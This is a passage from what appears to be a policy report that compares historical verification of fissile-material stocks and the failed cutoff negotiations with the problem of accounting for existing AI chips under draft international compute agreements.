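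These estimates assumed that inspectors had access to the plants while they were running, so they do not apply to material produced in earlier years. But they suggest that an accurate baseline would have been difficult to establish. If hundreds of inspectors at a working plant could miss half a per cent of its output, investigators with only old records would presumably miss more.

On 31 August 1962, the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, which had begun meeting in Geneva that year, received a British paper titled *The technical possibility of international control of fissile material production* (ENDC/60). The Americans had by then proposed a cutoff of fissile material production as part of the first stage of general disarmament, but in March they had not been ready to make specific proposals for finding secret factories.

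In June 1964 the United States presented its first specific public plan for verifying a cutoff. Inspectors would stay outside uranium enrichment plants and measure the electricity and uranium going in, then compare these with the declared output. They would have complete access to the plants that separate plutonium from used reactor fuel and could make a limited number of visits to suspected secret sites. These measures would not have established how much material a country had made before the cutoff.

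American negotiators had also found a way to reduce existing stocks without measuring them. In August 1960 they offered to transfer 30,000 kilograms of uranium-235 to peaceful uses if the Soviet Union did the same, and by 1962 they were willing to consider 50,000, enough for 2,000 weapons at 25 kilograms each. Inspectors can weigh a fixed quantity when a state hands it over, but they cannot verify a 10 per cent cut unless they know the total. The disadvantage of a fixed transfer is that it does not show how much material the state still has.

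### Soviet objections to a cutoff

The Soviet Union rejected a cutoff mainly because its stockpile was smaller. Secretary of State Christian Herter told the National Security Council in February 1960 that the United States had a ten-to-one stockpile advantage, which a cutoff would preserve. In July 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff projected a three-to-one advantage in nuclear material if production stopped in mid-1963. A Pentagon paper that November predicted that Moscow would refuse a cutoff because it "has not yet met its stockpile requirements" and because it did not want the inspections.

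The chief Soviet negotiator, Semyon Tsarapkin, confirmed much of this in February 1964. According to an American cable, he asked why Washington should expect his government to accept a cutoff when the Americans had been producing the material for five years longer. His case was stronger than the five years suggest, because most of the American lead came from the huge expansion of production during the 1950s. Even at the 1950–51 rate, five years of American production would have yielded enough for about 700 weapons, as much as the United States produced in five weeks in 1960. China could raise a similar objection to a production cap on chips, since it has about a seventh as much AI computing power as the United States on the estimates given earlier.

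William Foster, head of the American disarmament agency, replied that the United States had offered to give up more material than it would require from the Soviet Union. By 1969 American officials were describing the proposed ratio as 60 to 40. The table shows how this ratio would affect a three-to-one lead if the Americans began with 300 units and the Soviets with 100.

| | American stock | Soviet stock | Ratio | Difference |
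|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff only | 300 | 100 | 3 to 1 | 200 |
| Each side gives up 50 | 250 | 50 | 5 to 1 | 200 |
| Americans give up 60, Soviets 40 | 240 | 60 | 4 to 1 | 180 |

Equal transfers would have increased the ratio of American to Soviet stocks. An American position paper of March 1962 acknowledged that the Soviet stock would run out first if equal transfers continued. The 60 to 40 split would have reduced the absolute difference but still raised the ratio. To keep the ratio at three to one, the Americans would have had to give up three times as much as the Soviets.

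The Soviet Union proposed instead to destroy all nuclear weapons, which would have removed the American lead. The Soviet bloc also argued that a cutoff did too little. In the 1963 records of the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, the Czechoslovak delegate argues that the first stage of disarmament should remove the threat of nuclear war, and criticises the Western plan to halt production and transfer about 50 tons of uranium.

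Total destruction required an accounting that neither side could provide. Moscow also wanted to limit inspection while disarmament was under way. The British delegate, Joseph Godber, told the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament in 1962 that his Soviet colleague attached great importance to the principle that "the percentage of inspection must not exceed the percentage of disarmament". Godber thought a system of zones might satisfy this principle. When states had eliminated 10 per cent of their armaments, 10 per cent of the zones in each country would be open to inspection, and the other side would choose which ones. If a state kept its hidden weapons in a single zone and the other side chose at random, the weapons would have a 90 per cent chance of escaping inspection at that point. Inspectors could not confirm the starting total until nearly all the declared weapons were gone, which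 is when a hidden stock would be most valuable.

### Obstacle or pretext

Uncertainty about stocks was a real obstacle to abolishing nuclear weapons, because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could safely have destroyed its last bomb while the other might have kept several hundred. The United States admitted the problem in March 1955, although this weakened its own proposal. Melman, who strongly favoured disarmament, reached the same conclusion without access to secret information.

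Unaccounted material does much less to explain why the cutoff failed. The American plans left most existing material alone, and Tsarapkin complained about an American lead that both governments took for granted. Even if inspectors had been able to count every gram on each side, the Soviet Union would still have been behind and would probably still have refused. Uncertainty may have made a cutoff somewhat harder to accept. American estimates of the lead fell from ten to one in 1960 to a projected three to one for 1963, and a government that could not check such figures had reason to keep producing until it felt safe.

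Both sides also made proposals they did not expect the other to accept. The Soviet government warned in 1955 that states could make nuclear weapons secretly, but it continued to call for the destruction of all such weapons. In 1958 a CIA representative praised an American disarmament plan because it should convince allies and neutral countries that Washington wanted a reasonable solution. In 1961 George McGhee, a senior State Department official, thought Moscow was unlikely to accept a proposal linking the cutoff to the spread of nuclear weapons, but that the proposal would improve the American "public posture". Burr concludes that neither government let diplomacy override its military plans. Moscow also had reason to be suspicious of inspection, since Eisenhower had argued in private that verifying a cutoff would give the United States "broad access all through the Soviet Union".

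Others wanted to keep producing for reasons that did not depend on whether inspectors could account for past production. The Pentagon opposed a cutoff in 1960 because it wanted more material for air-defence and anti-missile weapons. Britain told the State Department in 1958 that even a temporary shutdown of its nuclear plants could bring economic ruin. A month later it said it could accept a cutoff if verification was adequate and the Americans supplied enough material to complete the British weapons programme.

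In 1964 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain each announced cuts in their planned production of fissile material for weapons. Sir Harold Beeley of Britain later told the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament that one session had ended promisingly with these announcements, but that the next had produced no agreement. The three governments could announce cuts without declaring their stocks or admitting inspectors, but other countries could not check the cuts, and each government could reverse its own.

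American support for a cutoff then weakened as the Soviet stock grew. In 1961 the Joint Chiefs judged that a cutoff "would not be disadvantageous" if certain conditions were met, but near the end of the decade they said they could not rule out a significant disadvantage. Glenn Seaborg, head of the Atomic Energy Commission, said the proposal had become "less advantageous, if advantageous at all" because the American lead was shrinking quickly. The idea returned after the Cold War, but in December 2023 the General Assembly was still urging governments to begin negotiations, according to UNIDIR's *Taking Stock of the Fissile Material Cut off Treaty Process* (2024).

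## Reconstructing past nuclear production, and how chips differ

After the Cold War, governments and independent physicists tried again to work out how much fissile material each country had already made, which negotiators in the 1950s had been unable to do. They compared old records with one another and measured traces that production had left in reactors and waste. These methods have greatly reduced the uncertainty, but for the largest programmes it still amounts to enough material for hundreds of weapons.

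### The American accounts

Nuclear plants keep records of how much material they hold. The amount staff measure usually differs from the amount on record, and this gap is called the inventory difference. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Plutonium Removals*, such gaps come from material stuck inside equipment, waste that is hard to measure, unmeasured spills and rounding errors. Theft could also cause a gap, so the department investigates each one.

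The United States published its plutonium accounts in 1996 and updated them in the U.S. Department of Energy's *The United States Plutonium Balance, 1944-2009* (2012). The government had acquired 111.7 tonnes since 1944. Weapon tests, waste, radioactive decay and other removals accounted for 14.0 tonnes. After a small adjustment, 97.8 tonnes should have remained, but the stock was 95.4 tonnes, leaving an inventory difference of 2.4 tonnes. The difference had shrunk from 2.8 tonnes in the 1996 accounts because workers clearing out the Rocky Flats and Hanford sites recovered 0.4 tonnes.

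Officials suspect that much of the rest left the plants in waste whose plutonium content the operators had understated. The waste is hard to measure. The department estimated in 2012 that it contained 9.7 tonnes of plutonium, while the Institute for Policy Studies' *Plutonium Wastes from the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Complex* gives a preliminary figure of 12.7 tonnes. The 3-tonne gap between these estimates is larger than the whole inventory difference.

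For highly enriched uranium, the declared inventory difference was 3.2 tonnes of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Global Fissile Material Report 2009* equates this uranium and the original 2.8 tonnes of plutonium with more than 1,000 nuclear weapons. A more cautious assumption of 4 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium per weapon gives about 830. The material is probably in pipes and waste, but the American government cannot show where all of it went, even with full access to its own plants and records.

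The United States also made a larger mistake in 1994, when officials announced that the country had produced 994 tonnes of highly enriched uranium. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Highly Enriched Uranium* gives a corrected total of 1,045 tonnes. The extra 51 tonnes would be enough for about 2,000 weapons if all of it were weapon-grade. The first figure came from incomplete management reports. British auditors had similar trouble because some of their early records lacked units and others lacked enrichment levels.

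### A check against uranium purchases

These accounts came from the government that owned the weapons, so outsiders looked for ways to test them. *Consistency Tests for the Declarations of U.S. Fissile-Material Production* (von Hippel, 2011) compares the declared production with the amount of uranium the government had bought. Enrichment plants separate uranium-235 from the heavier uranium-238 without creating or destroying any. All the uranium-235 the government bought must therefore have ended up in highly enriched uranium, the depleted uranium left over from enrichment, unused stocks, or reactors that consumed it.

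Between 1944 and 1971 the government bought about 250,000 tonnes of natural uranium. At 0.72 per cent uranium-235, this contained 1,800 tonnes of the isotope.

| Uranium-235 | Tonnes |
|---|---|
| Bought in natural uranium | 1,800 |
| Unused, at enrichment plants | −250 |
| Unused, in stocks of reactor fuel | −55 |
| **Used** | **1,495** |
| In highly enriched uranium | 750 |
| Consumed in reactors that made plutonium | 100 |
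| In depleted uranium from making highly enriched uranium | 550 |
| In depleted uranium from making reactor fuel | 69 |
| **Accounted for** | **1,469** |

The gap is 26 tonnes, or 1.7 per cent, a closer match than von Hippel thinks the uncertainties justify. For example, natural uranium is 0.72 per cent uranium-235 by number of atoms but 0.711 per cent by weight, and using the weight figure would lower the total for purchases by 22 tonnes and remove most of the gap.

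The check is good at catching large omissions. If the declaration had left out 10% of the highly enriched uranium, 75 tonnes would be missing from the product and 55 from the depleted uranium, a gap of 130 tonnes. Leaving out 2% would produce a gap of 26 tonnes, the same as the one von Hippel found and considered reassuring. But 2% of the American total is 15 tonnes, enough for about 600 weapons.

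Two other records support the declarations. Declared uranium production matches the enrichment work the plants reported until about 1964, when they began making large amounts of fuel for power stations. For plutonium, a reactor's total heat output indicates how much it could have made, because fission produces both heat and the neutrons that turn uranium-238 into plutonium. The first eight reactors at Hanford made about 0.9 tonnes of plutonium per terawatt-day of heat, close to the 0.87 tonnes a physicist had calculated for the design.

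The reactors at Savannah River made only 0.57 tonnes of plutonium per terawatt-day, mainly because operators used many of the neutrons to make tritium, another weapon ingredient. At Hanford's rate, they would have made about 57 tonnes of plutonium while generating the same heat, instead of the declared 36. Heat records alone can't show which of the two materials a reactor made, so an inspector would have to verify the tritium as well.

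The agreement is more convincing because the American government had released most of this evidence in the 1970s and 1980s, so any false declaration it made later would have had to match figures that were already public. Scientific American's *Stopping the Production of Fissile Materials for Weapons* (1985) used the heat data to estimate that American weapons contained about 100 tonnes of plutonium. The government later declared a total stock of 99.5 tonnes for 1994, although not all of that was for weapons.

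Moscow had published nothing comparable, so the same article estimated Soviet production from krypton-85, a radioactive gas that escapes when plants extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. Scientists had measured the gas in the atmosphere since the 1950s. After subtracting the other known sources, the article concluded that the Soviet Union had released about as much krypton-85 as the United States.

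### Traces in reactors and waste

Someone who knows a plant well can invent consistent records for it. *Nuclear Archaeology* (Fetter, 1993) describes two ways to do this. A state that had secretly extracted plutonium could claim that it had never refuelled its reactor. A state that had made highly enriched uranium could claim to have used the same raw uranium and enrichment work to make a larger amount of ordinary reactor fuel. Fetter proposed looking for physical evidence of how the plants had actually operated, and "nuclear archaeology" became the name of the field.

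The best-developed method works on reactors with a graphite core, which the first five nuclear powers all used in their early weapons programmes. Even very pure graphite contains a little boron. Natural boron has about four atoms of boron-11 for every atom of boron-10. Boron-10 absorbs neutrons far more readily, so it disappears as the reactor runs, and the ratio of boron-11 to boron-10 rises. Inspectors can take 50 to 100 samples from different parts of the core, work out how many neutrons passed through each place, and use a computer model to calculate how much plutonium the reactor made over its lifetime.

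Fetter expected such methods to be accurate to about 10 per cent. The International Panel on Fissile Materials later put the error at 3 to 7 per cent, depending on how much inspectors know about the reactor. In a full test on a British power reactor, the result differed from the operator's records by considerably less than the expected 5 per cent.

Whether an uncertainty of 3 to 7 percent is acceptable depends on the size of the programme. For a reactor that made 50 kilograms of plutonium, it would be 1.5 to 3.5 kilograms, less than one warhead's worth. For the 67 tonnes made at Hanford, it would be 2 to 4.7 tonnes, enough for roughly 500 to 1,200 warheads.

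Uranium enrichment leaves fainter traces, found in the depleted uranium rather than in the plant. By Fetter's figures, a tonne of depleted uranium could be left over from making either 5.5 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium or 220 kilograms of reactor fuel. Measuring a third isotope, uranium-234, can help distinguish the two. Enriching uranium to weapon grade removes more of it, so the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-234 in the depleted uranium is 10 to 12 per cent higher than after making reactor fuel. But the uranium-234 content of natural ore can vary by more than 10 per cent, so inspectors need to know where the uranium came from.

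Researchers are also studying the waste from plutonium extraction, as in *Towards inferring reactor operations from high-level waste* (2024). All these methods require samples from a known plant or its waste. They can show that a declared reactor made more plutonium than its owner admitted, but they cannot reveal a reactor unknown to inspectors.

### South Africa's and North Korea's declarations

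In July 1991, South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. It agreed to inspections in September and gave the IAEA a list of its nuclear facilities and materials. The IAEA's member states then asked the agency to verify that the list was complete (IAEA, *Report on the Completeness of the Inventory of South Africa's Nuclear Installations*, 1992).

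The inventory included several hundred kilograms of enriched uranium. In an interview published by PNNL, an American national laboratory, inspector Demetrius Perricos recalls that the South Africans had already dismantled their bombs, melted the uranium into ingots and put it in a safe. They declared the ingots but did not mention the bombs. President de Klerk revealed the weapons programme only in March 1993, when he announced that the country had built six of seven planned nuclear devices and later dismantled them.

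*在南非的核查* (von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, 1995) describes how inspectors in South Africa examined operating and accounting records from the years of production and analysed the nuclear material itself. They also needed access to plants that had already closed. After de Klerk's announcement, the IAEA added weapons experts to the team.

Inspectors in South Africa found no evidence of missing material, but nobody could establish the exact past output of the enrichment plant. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium as a significant quantity, and an error of only 5 per cent in a stock of 500 kilograms equals that amount. South Africa was an unusually favourable case because it had a small programme with a single enrichment plant, it had kept all the depleted uranium, and its government wanted to prove that it had disarmed.

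North Korea did not cooperate in this way. According to Fetter, it claimed in the early 1990s that its reactor had run only at low power and without refuelling. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995) says that IAEA investigations in 1992 showed the government was hiding how much nuclear material it had produced. Baker adds that tips from other governments helped the agency conclude that North Korea's reports were false and that the country probably had secret facilities.

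A second attempt began in 2008. North Korea handed the United States about 18,000 pages of operating records and gave China a declaration that has not been made public. According to some press reports, the declaration listed a stock of 37 kilograms of plutonium. According to others, it listed 30.8 kilograms extracted and 2 kilograms used in the country's 2006 nuclear test. Outside experts' estimates of the amount extracted ranged from 28 to 50 kilograms.

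Much of that range came from uncertainty about the reactor's power and how much of the year it ran. The reactor made about 0.89 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day of heat. It would have made 4.5 kilograms a year if it ran at 20 megawatts for 70 per cent of the year, and 6.5 kilograms if it ran at 25 megawatts for 80 per cent of the year. Over five years, the difference is about 10 kilograms, enough for two warheads.

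Graphite samples could have settled most of this. American officials thought North Korea had agreed to sampling in October 2008, but North Korea denied it soon after the United States removed the country from its list of state sponsors of terrorism. Six months later, North Korea announced that it would restart the reactor. South Africa's government had helped inspectors, but North Korea did not give them permission to drill, so they could not use a method accurate enough to answer the question.

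### Should a cutoff cover existing stocks?

In December 1993 the UN General Assembly called for a cutoff treaty, and in March 1995 the Conference on Disarmament agreed on a mandate to negotiate one, known as the Shannon mandate after the Canadian diplomat who drafted it. Governments disagreed about existing stocks, so the mandate left the matter open. It "does not preclude any delegation from raising" past production during the talks.

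von Hippel (1999), in *The FMCT and Cuts in Fissile Material Stockpiles*, explains why compromise was difficult. The five recognised nuclear powers had apparently all stopped producing material for weapons, so a cutoff would have cost them little. The United States planned to keep about 47 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium, enough for nearly 12,000 warheads at 4 kilograms each. Many non-aligned countries wanted the treaty to require deep cuts in such stocks, and Indonesia's ambassador warned that otherwise it would be "a mere non-proliferation measure". The nuclear powers preferred to negotiate reductions among themselves. Von Hippel suggested banning production by treaty while the largest holders made separate commitments to declare and reduce their stocks.

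Pakistan, by contrast, objects because it fears that a cutoff would leave it permanently behind India. In 2010, Burr described Pakistan as blocking negotiations to gain time to build up its stockpile. Burr compared this to the Soviet position in the 1960s and mentioned suspicions that China was content to let Pakistan take the blame. As of 2026, three decades after the Shannon mandate, no cutoff treaty is in force.

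The United States and the Soviet Union made more progress by limiting missiles and launchers. Each side could count the other's missile silos, submarines and bombers by satellite, without permission. Later treaties added declarations and on-site inspections, first for intermediate-range missiles and then for long-range ones. Because the treaties did not limit plutonium, neither side had to prove how much it had made.

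As a result, the treaties left out many warheads and plutonium cores. START II, signed in 1993, would have limited each side to between 3,000 and 3,500 deployed long-range warheads. The United States still planned to keep a total of about 10,000 warheads, plus plutonium cores for another 5,000. In 1994 Washington and Moscow agreed to exchange detailed data on their arsenals, but they never did. They accepted this uncertainty partly because a stored warhead can't reach its target until someone loads it onto a missile or aircraft.

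### Chips and fissile material compared

The nuclear record is a better guide to some parts of the chip problem than to others. The table compares AI chips with weapons material, using the earlier estimates of failure rates and growth.

| | Fissile material | AI chips | Effect on a chip baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Durability | Plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,000 years | Probably a few per cent fail each year | Easier, but slowly |
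| Form | Bulk material that plants dissolve, melt and mix | Separate items, often with serial numbers | Easier |
| Makers | Mostly each nuclear state's own plants | A few companies, which mostly sell to others | Easier |
| Owners | Mostly governments | Many companies, some of them unidentified | Harder |
| Age | Mostly decades old | Mostly under two years old | Easier for now |
| Growth | Slow or none in most nuclear states | More than doubles each year | Harder |
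| Signs of use | A stored bomb needs almost no power | Running chips draw power and give off heat | Easier, except in storage |
| Physical traces | In reactors, depleted uranium and waste | Nothing comparable | Harder |
| Hidden amount that matters | About 4 kg of plutonium | About a hundred chips to many thousands | Depends on the rule |

Serial numbers may help the most in accounting for chips. Chips also do not get stuck in pipes or dissolve in acid, as plutonium can. Nobody can say which 2.4 tonnes of plutonium make up the American inventory difference, because plutonium has no serial numbers. If a manufacturer's records show 100,000 serial numbers sold to one company and inspectors find 97,000, they have a list of the 3,000 chips the company must explain. Some will have broken or changed hands, but the company can account for each of these separately by producing the dead chip or an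 invoice.

This works only if the manufacturer's list is complete and honest. In the nuclear programmes, the state that made the declaration had usually run the plants and kept the records itself. A buyer of Nvidia chips cannot rewrite the records of Nvidia or TSMC, which makes the chips. This advantage is smaller for Chinese chips that never leave China, because a government that wanted to hide them could put pressure on both the maker and the buyer. Foreign governments might also doubt records that American companies keep under American law.

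Ownership is more complicated for chips. Until 1964, only the government could own fissile material under American law, so all the material in the first two decades of accounts had one owner, even though contractors ran the plants. AI chips belong to many companies, which lease them, resell them and move them between countries. More than a fifth of the computing capacity sold by the end of 2025 has no named owner in public data.

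A mistake in a plutonium baseline is effectively permanent, because 99.9 per cent of a hidden stock of plutonium-239 remains after 20 years. Hidden chips wear out faster, but this helps inspectors only over long periods. If 4 per cent failed each year and nobody replaced them, 44 per cent would still work after 20 years. In the meantime, better algorithms could make the surviving chips more useful than the whole hidden stock had been at the start.

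Most AI chips are new enough that the sellers' invoices still exist and the people who installed them remember the work, but governments could lose this advantage by waiting. Two thirds of the American plutonium discrepancy arose before the late 1960s, when measurements were poor, and by the 1990s auditors had only summaries of many of the early records. The stock of AI chips is also growing much faster than nuclear stockpiles did in the 1990s, so the same percentage error leaves more chips unaccounted for each year.

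Baker points out that chips have no obvious equivalent of environmental sampling, in which inspectors look for particles that escape from uranium plants. The boron in reactor graphite provides a record of the reactor's whole life, whether or not the operator kept one, but a chip has no comparable mark showing which models it trained. If its owner deletes the logs, inspectors may never learn what it computed.

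Inspectors could still use checks like von Hippel's. They could check purchases of high-speed memory instead of uranium, since every leading AI chip needs a known amount. They could check output from the few factories that package the chips instead of enrichment work, and a data centre's electricity bills instead of reactor heat. These checks would have the same weakness as the uranium balance. Even if they were accurate to 2 per cent, they could miss 400,000 H100-equivalents in a stock of 20 million.

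Electricity use can help inspectors find hidden chips but not stored warheads, which can sit in a bunker for years and still be ready for use. To train a large model, hidden chips have to run for weeks or months, drawing power that meters or satellites may detect if the site is large enough.

The hardest thing to compare between nuclear weapons and chips is how much a small hidden stock can do. *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (Fetter, 1998) lists among the usual reasons for pessimism that a handful of nuclear weapons would give a state enormous advantages over opponents that had none. A handful hardly matters while both sides keep large arsenals. Scientific American's 1985 article treated secret production of up to 1 per cent of a superpower's stock each year as tolerable because it would barely change the balance, even though it was enough for hundreds of warheads.

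Chips have no fixed threshold of this kind, because the number needed for a violation depends on the limit. One warhead's plutonium was about 0.004 per cent of the American stock in 1994. If training runs above 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP were banned, a violator would need about 16,000 H100s running for two years, or 0.08 per cent of a world stock of 20 million. Inspectors could therefore miss a share of the chips up to about 20 times one warhead's share of the plutonium before a violation became possible. Under a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, 117 H100s could break the rule in 100 days. That is 0.0006 per cent of the stock, so the baseline would have to be about seven times as precise as one that could account for a single American warhead.

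Finding a hidden cluster may also achieve less than finding a hidden bomb. Inspectors can take a bomb apart if they find it before anyone uses it, but once a cluster has finished training a model, its owner may already have copied the model to other computers, and seizing the chips would not get it back.

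## How draft agreements deal with existing chips

An agreement can require registration of existing chips, restrict what they compute, provide for their purchase, or set its limits low enough to allow for some hidden chips. Security features inside the chips could support any of these approaches.

| Approach | What happens to existing chips | What inspectors need to know first |
|---|---|---|
| Register and consolidate | Owners declare them and move small clusters to monitored sites | Where every cluster above the threshold is |
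| Limit use | Owners keep them but may not run large training jobs | Where every cluster big enough for a forbidden run is |
| Buy or store | Governments pay owners to hand them over | Nothing at first, because owners come forward |
| Leave a margin | Some stay hidden, and the limits allow for it | The largest plausible hidden stock |
| Add security features | New chips have them, and old ones need a retrofit | For a retrofit, where the old chips are |

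### Registers and monitored sites

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has the most detailed plan for existing chips. It applies to any "covered chip cluster", meaning a set of AI chips with more computing speed or more memory than 16 H100s. Chips belong to the same set if they are in one place, if links faster than 25 gigabits a second connect their servers, or if they work together on a job. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any private individual would exceed this threshold by accident, but a small company with three standard eight-chip servers in one building would exceed it.

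The memory limit covers some chips that the speed limit alone would not. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total. An H200 is no faster than an H100 but has 141 gigabytes, so an owner could keep only nine H200s outside the system.

Scher and colleagues chose a threshold of 16 as a compromise, because a lower one would be safer but harder to enforce. A cluster of 16 would need two years to complete the smallest forbidden training run, which makes cheating impractical. They think the threshold might still have to fall to eight.

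Each country would have 120 days to send a register of these clusters to an international technical body. The register would give the chips' location, type and number, their serial numbers where available, and the links between them. Countries would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

Within the same 120 days, countries would have to bring the clusters into monitored sites. Data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could mostly stay where they are, with cameras and inspectors added. Clusters with fewer than 1,000 would have to move. Their owners would keep ownership of the chips and could use them remotely, much as cloud customers do now.

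The main objection to a register is that a government can leave chips out of it. Scher and colleagues reply that inspectors can compare the register with several years of sales records from chipmakers and server companies. They argue that even secret government programmes probably bought their chips through channels that investigators can trace. This argument is convincing for Nvidia chips, but much less so for chips that China both makes and uses domestically. The draft also relies on whistleblowers, whom Scher and colleagues consider more useful for checking a foreign government than for finding private owners at home.

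A broken chip would count as working until the technical body certified its destruction, and owners could not salvage or sell its parts without permission. This would prevent a government from accounting for a missing chip by saying that it had failed and been scrapped. But if 4 per cent of a stock of 20 million H100-equivalents failed each year, inspectors would have to certify the destruction of about 2,200 a day.

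### The two-year timetable

An appendix to the draft gives a timetable for inspectors to reach the clusters, starting with the largest. The table combines this timetable with the time each cluster needs to reach the draft's two training thresholds. Runs above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP need approval, and runs above 10<sup>24</sup> are forbidden.

| Cluster (H100s) | Time to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | Time to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Registered by |
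|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 seconds | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 11.7 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never |

A cluster of 100,000 H100s could finish a forbidden run in under three hours, before the first day was over. For the listed sizes from 10,000 down to 16, the inspection deadline comes no later than the cluster could finish such a run. For example, a cluster of 1,000 H100s needs 11.7 days, and inspectors should reach it by day 10. The protection is weaker for sizes in between. Inspectors might not reach a cluster of 900 H100s until day 100, and by then it could have done almost eight times as much computation as the largest permitted run.

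The appendix's timetable also conflicts with the treaty text. Article V gives countries 120 days to register and consolidate every covered cluster, but according to the appendix, finding clusters of 16 to 100 H100s is expected to take two years. On that schedule, most countries with many small clusters would be in breach when the 120 days ended.

Day 1 is possible only after long preparation. Scher and colleagues assume that governments will already be tracking clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents, and will have trained inspectors and prepared sites to receive chips. Inspectors would then have to arrive at every major data centre at once to stop owners from removing chips. There could be anywhere from a few hundred to more than a thousand such sites, though many contain few AI chips. For comparison, the IAEA monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, and it has been building up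 its inspectorate since the 1950s.

Moving the small clusters could take longer than finding them. Nobody has published a count of the chips in clusters of fewer than 1,000. If they made up 5 per cent of a stock of 20 million, the monitored sites would need about 1.6 gigawatts of extra power to run them, and data centres are already short of electricity. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments might have to build new capacity. Until it was ready, inspectors could keep the chips switched off in storage.

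The early deadlines look achievable for large commercial data centres in cooperating countries, which probably hold most chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that inspectors would register most chips quickly, although registering most clusters would take much longer. They base this on a statistical curve fitted to known AI supercomputers, a sample that may underrepresent small and secret clusters. The two-year deadline for the smallest clusters looks much less plausible, at least if a rival has to verify it, because satellites struggle to find sites with fewer than about 10,000 H100s.

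Scher and colleagues also consider a slower schedule that would begin with clusters above 100,000 H100-equivalents and give countries ten days to declare them. Inspectors could keep up with this schedule, but governments would have more time to hide chips.

### Selling chips and selling the machines that make them

The draft would let factories keep making AI chips as long as inspectors tracked each one to a monitored site. The United States and China, which would jointly run the agreement, could set an annual limit on production. Member countries could normally buy AI chips from one another, but sales of chip-making equipment would need approval from both the United States and China.

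Scher and colleagues treat chips more leniently than chip factories because they expect a chip to be useful for "only a few years", whereas a factory can make new ones for much longer. They worry that a country might join the agreement, build a chip industry and then leave.

The evidence on failure rates suggests that chips last longer than this, but the argument doesn't depend on a short lifespan. Suppose a country imports 100,000 H100s, then leaves the agreement, and 4 per cent of its chips fail each year. Five years later it still has about 82,000. If it had instead acquired a factory that makes 100,000 chips a year, it would have about 460,000, and the number would still be rising.

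Durable chips make withdrawal more dangerous than the draft's reasoning implies. The draft tries to deal with this by requiring a departing country to give 12 months' notice and to hand over or disable its covered clusters. A government determined to leave might refuse, as Scher and colleagues recognise when they discuss North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They suggest that countries could place their most important data centres in third countries, which could seize them.

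### Limits on use

Under the draft, monitored chips could still run existing AI models, so owners would keep most of their current income. Inspectors would have to verify that the chips were not training new models above the limit. They could measure power and network traffic, have operators declare their computing jobs, and rerun some of those jobs to see whether the results matched. If these checks did not give enough assurance, the chips would have to be switched off.

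One of the simpler methods is to replace the fast cables between chips with slow ones. With 2025 algorithms, training a model needed far more communication between chips than running one, so slow cables would prevent training but still allow finished models to run. But developers are learning to train with less communication. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites start-ups that have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Those models are small by current standards, but the cable method will become less reliable if the trend continues.

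Software may also be able to recognise training from power use and other measurements. Ansari reports 95 per cent accuracy in tests with cooperative users. Nobody has systematically tested such software against users who disguise their work.

A use limit leaves the chips in place, so a country could break out of the agreement more quickly. In principle, the estimated 14.4 million H100-equivalents in the United States could perform 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in about 19 hours, and China's 2 million could do so in about six days. If governments destroyed the chips and the factories, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues accept the risk because existing AI services are valuable and because they expect inspectors to notice a breakout. They also suggest that the United States and China could install switches in each other's data centres that would permanently disable the chips,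 though neither country would find this easy to accept.

### Buying and storing chips

Governments could also pay owners to give up chips, or offer them cheap electricity for keeping the chips at a monitored site. Scher and colleagues think such schemes could bring in many of the small clusters. The schemes would also buy broken chips, at a lower price, to prevent secret repairs.

The cost depends on how many chips the scheme covers. At $30,000 each, a million H100s would cost $30 billion and 20 million would cost $600 billion. Owners might ask for more than the purchase price. At October 2026 rents, an H100 that is always in use earns about $18,000 a year after running costs, so $30,000 would be less than two years' profit. A government that forced owners to sell would still have to pay them. In the United States, the Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the government takes private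 property.

A purchase scheme can start without a baseline, because owners identify themselves. A government with a secret cluster won't take part, since selling the chips would reveal it. The scheme could still make that cluster easier to find, because inspectors can cross every chip they receive off the makers' sales records and concentrate on the rest. The scheme would have to exclude chips made after a certain date, or dealers would buy new ones to sell to the purchasing government.

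### Allowing for undeclared chips

Negotiators can allow for chips that inspectors miss by lowering the limit on declared chips. Suppose two countries agree that neither should have more than a million H100s, and inspectors might overlook 100,000 on each side. The limit on declared chips would then be 900,000.

This is unfair to an honest country, which has to give up 100,000 chips to allow for cheating it hasn't done. The two sides would also disagree about the size of the margin. Epoch AI's estimate of the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and negotiators could defend almost any number in that range. The two sides could start with a large margin and reduce it as inspectors accounted for more chips.

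A low training limit also provides a margin. Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous AI, so they set the limit at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, partly to leave room for better algorithms. Suppose dangerous AI would take 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP with today's methods. A hidden cluster of 117 H100s could break the limit in 100 days, but it would have done only about a thousandth of the training needed to produce dangerous AI, so inspectors could miss it without serious harm.

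Better algorithms would gradually use up this thousandfold margin. It would last about six years if efficiency tripled every year, or 17 years if restrictions on research limited the improvement to a factor of 1.5 a year. If the danger begins at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP instead, the margin is only tenfold and would last two years at the faster rate or less than six at the slower one.

### Security features in new chips

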